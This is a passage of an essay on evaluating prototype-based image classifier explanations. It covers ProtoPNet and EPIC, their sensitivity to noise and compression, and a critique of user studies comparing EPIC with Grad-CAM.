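One prototype showed a patch of a spotted catbird. According to its scores, texture, contrast and saturation mattered but hue didn't, although most people would expect the prototype to match green things. The researchers checked this with photographs of other species that matched the prototype strongly. The birds in them had dotted patterns and were not necessarily green, which is good evidence that the scores were right in this case.

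The scores for whole prototypes are harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues average the importance over all 5,994 training photographs, but each species has only about 30. The average therefore mostly describes photographs of other species, which usually match the prototype poorly. They also call a property important whenever its average is above zero. The median was close to zero for all five properties, so by this rule each property is important for about half the prototypes. A stronger change in hue would have made hue important for more of them. Comparing two prototypes on the same property avoids this problem.

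The study also found that 82 of the 2,000 prototypes were exact duplicates of others. When a photograph matches two identical prototypes, the explanation lists one piece of evidence as two.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that ProtoPNet's comparisons can depend on things that people hardly notice, as well as on visible features such as hue and shape. Specially constructed noise and the traces left by JPEG compression could both lead the network to make incoherent decisions. They describe this as a gap between similarity in the network's feature space and similarity in the image. The 2020 method wasn't designed for this problem, and none of its five alterations involves compression. It would be easy to add a test that compresses each photograph and measures how much the similarity changes. This would reveal a dependence on compression,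 but someone would first have to think of testing for it.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) conclude in *Birds look like cars* that people cannot reliably judge by eye what a prototype-based network treats as similar, so its explanations can create a false sense of security.

This problem applies fully to channels. EPIC's purity measure makes a channel's top images similar in feature space, which is the kind of similarity that Hoffmann and colleagues question. But the effect of altering an image is simpler to measure for a channel than for a ProtoPNet prototype. Suppose a channel's top images show red wings, its mean activation on a photograph is 5, and its weight for "cardinal" is 1.5. If changing the hue lowers the mean to 4.8, the channel's contribution falls by 0.3 points. If distorting the shapes lowers the mean to 1, the contribution falls by 6 points. "Red wings" would then be a poor label,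 because the colour hardly affects the channel's contribution.

### What people can do with the explanations

HIVE, a large 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, compared how people use visual explanations from prototype-based networks and from other methods, including Grad-CAM, a heatmap method closely related to class activation mapping. The explanations tended to make people trust predictions, even wrong ones, and didn't help them enough to tell which predictions were right. Baniecki and Biecek connect these results with visual confirmation bias. People tend to see what they expect to see, so someone told that two patches match will usually find a resemblance.

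Borycki and colleagues evaluated EPIC in two user studies with 60 participants per dataset. In one, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The results for ImageNet were:

| Explanation | Correct predictions judged rightly | Incorrect predictions judged rightly |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 63.7% | 44.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 44.8% |

With EPIC, participants correctly rejected 44.7% of the incorrect predictions and accepted the other 55.3%. They accepted 63.7% of the correct predictions, a difference of only 8.4 percentage points. With Grad-CAM, the difference was 15.6 points. These figures don't support Borycki and colleagues' claim that EPIC is easier to interpret than heatmap methods.

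They don't show that EPIC is worse, either. The Grad-CAM figures appear to come from HIVE rather than from EPIC's own participants. If so, the two groups were recruited years apart and may have seen different photographs and predictions. Chance could also explain much of the gap. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 60 people would differ by 7 points or more about one time in eight, even if the explanations were equally good.

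EPIC is even harder to compare with InfoDisent and PIP-Net, because those methods change the classifier. Study participants then judge the predictions of a different network, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot, so a higher score would not necessarily mean a better explanation. If the scores come from separate studies, differences between the participants add to the uncertainty. EPIC and Grad-CAM can both explain the same unmodified network, so researchers could compare them fairly by showing everyone the same predictions and randomly assigning each person to one of the two methods.

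Such an experiment would also need a group that saw no explanation, because many people can recognise a snake or a fire engine in a photograph and reject a wrong prediction without help from prototypes.

In EPIC's other study, participants had to work out which class the network had predicted, and 56.8% of their answers were correct. That is only slightly better than chance if they chose between two classes, but more than twice the chance rate if they chose among four. This task is closer to the purpose of an explanation than judging whether the prediction was correct, because it concerns what the network did. But if the prototypes show blue jays, a participant can choose "blue jay" without knowing which part of the photograph mattered or why the patches matched.

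Planting a fault in the network makes a stricter test, because the researchers then know what the network relies on. Achtibat and colleagues did this when they asked people whether a black border had influenced a prediction. The stop signs with yellow squares would work well for testing EPIC, if participants didn't know about the square in advance. Participants would see the prototypes behind a prediction and say what the network had relied on, and the researchers could count how many named the square.
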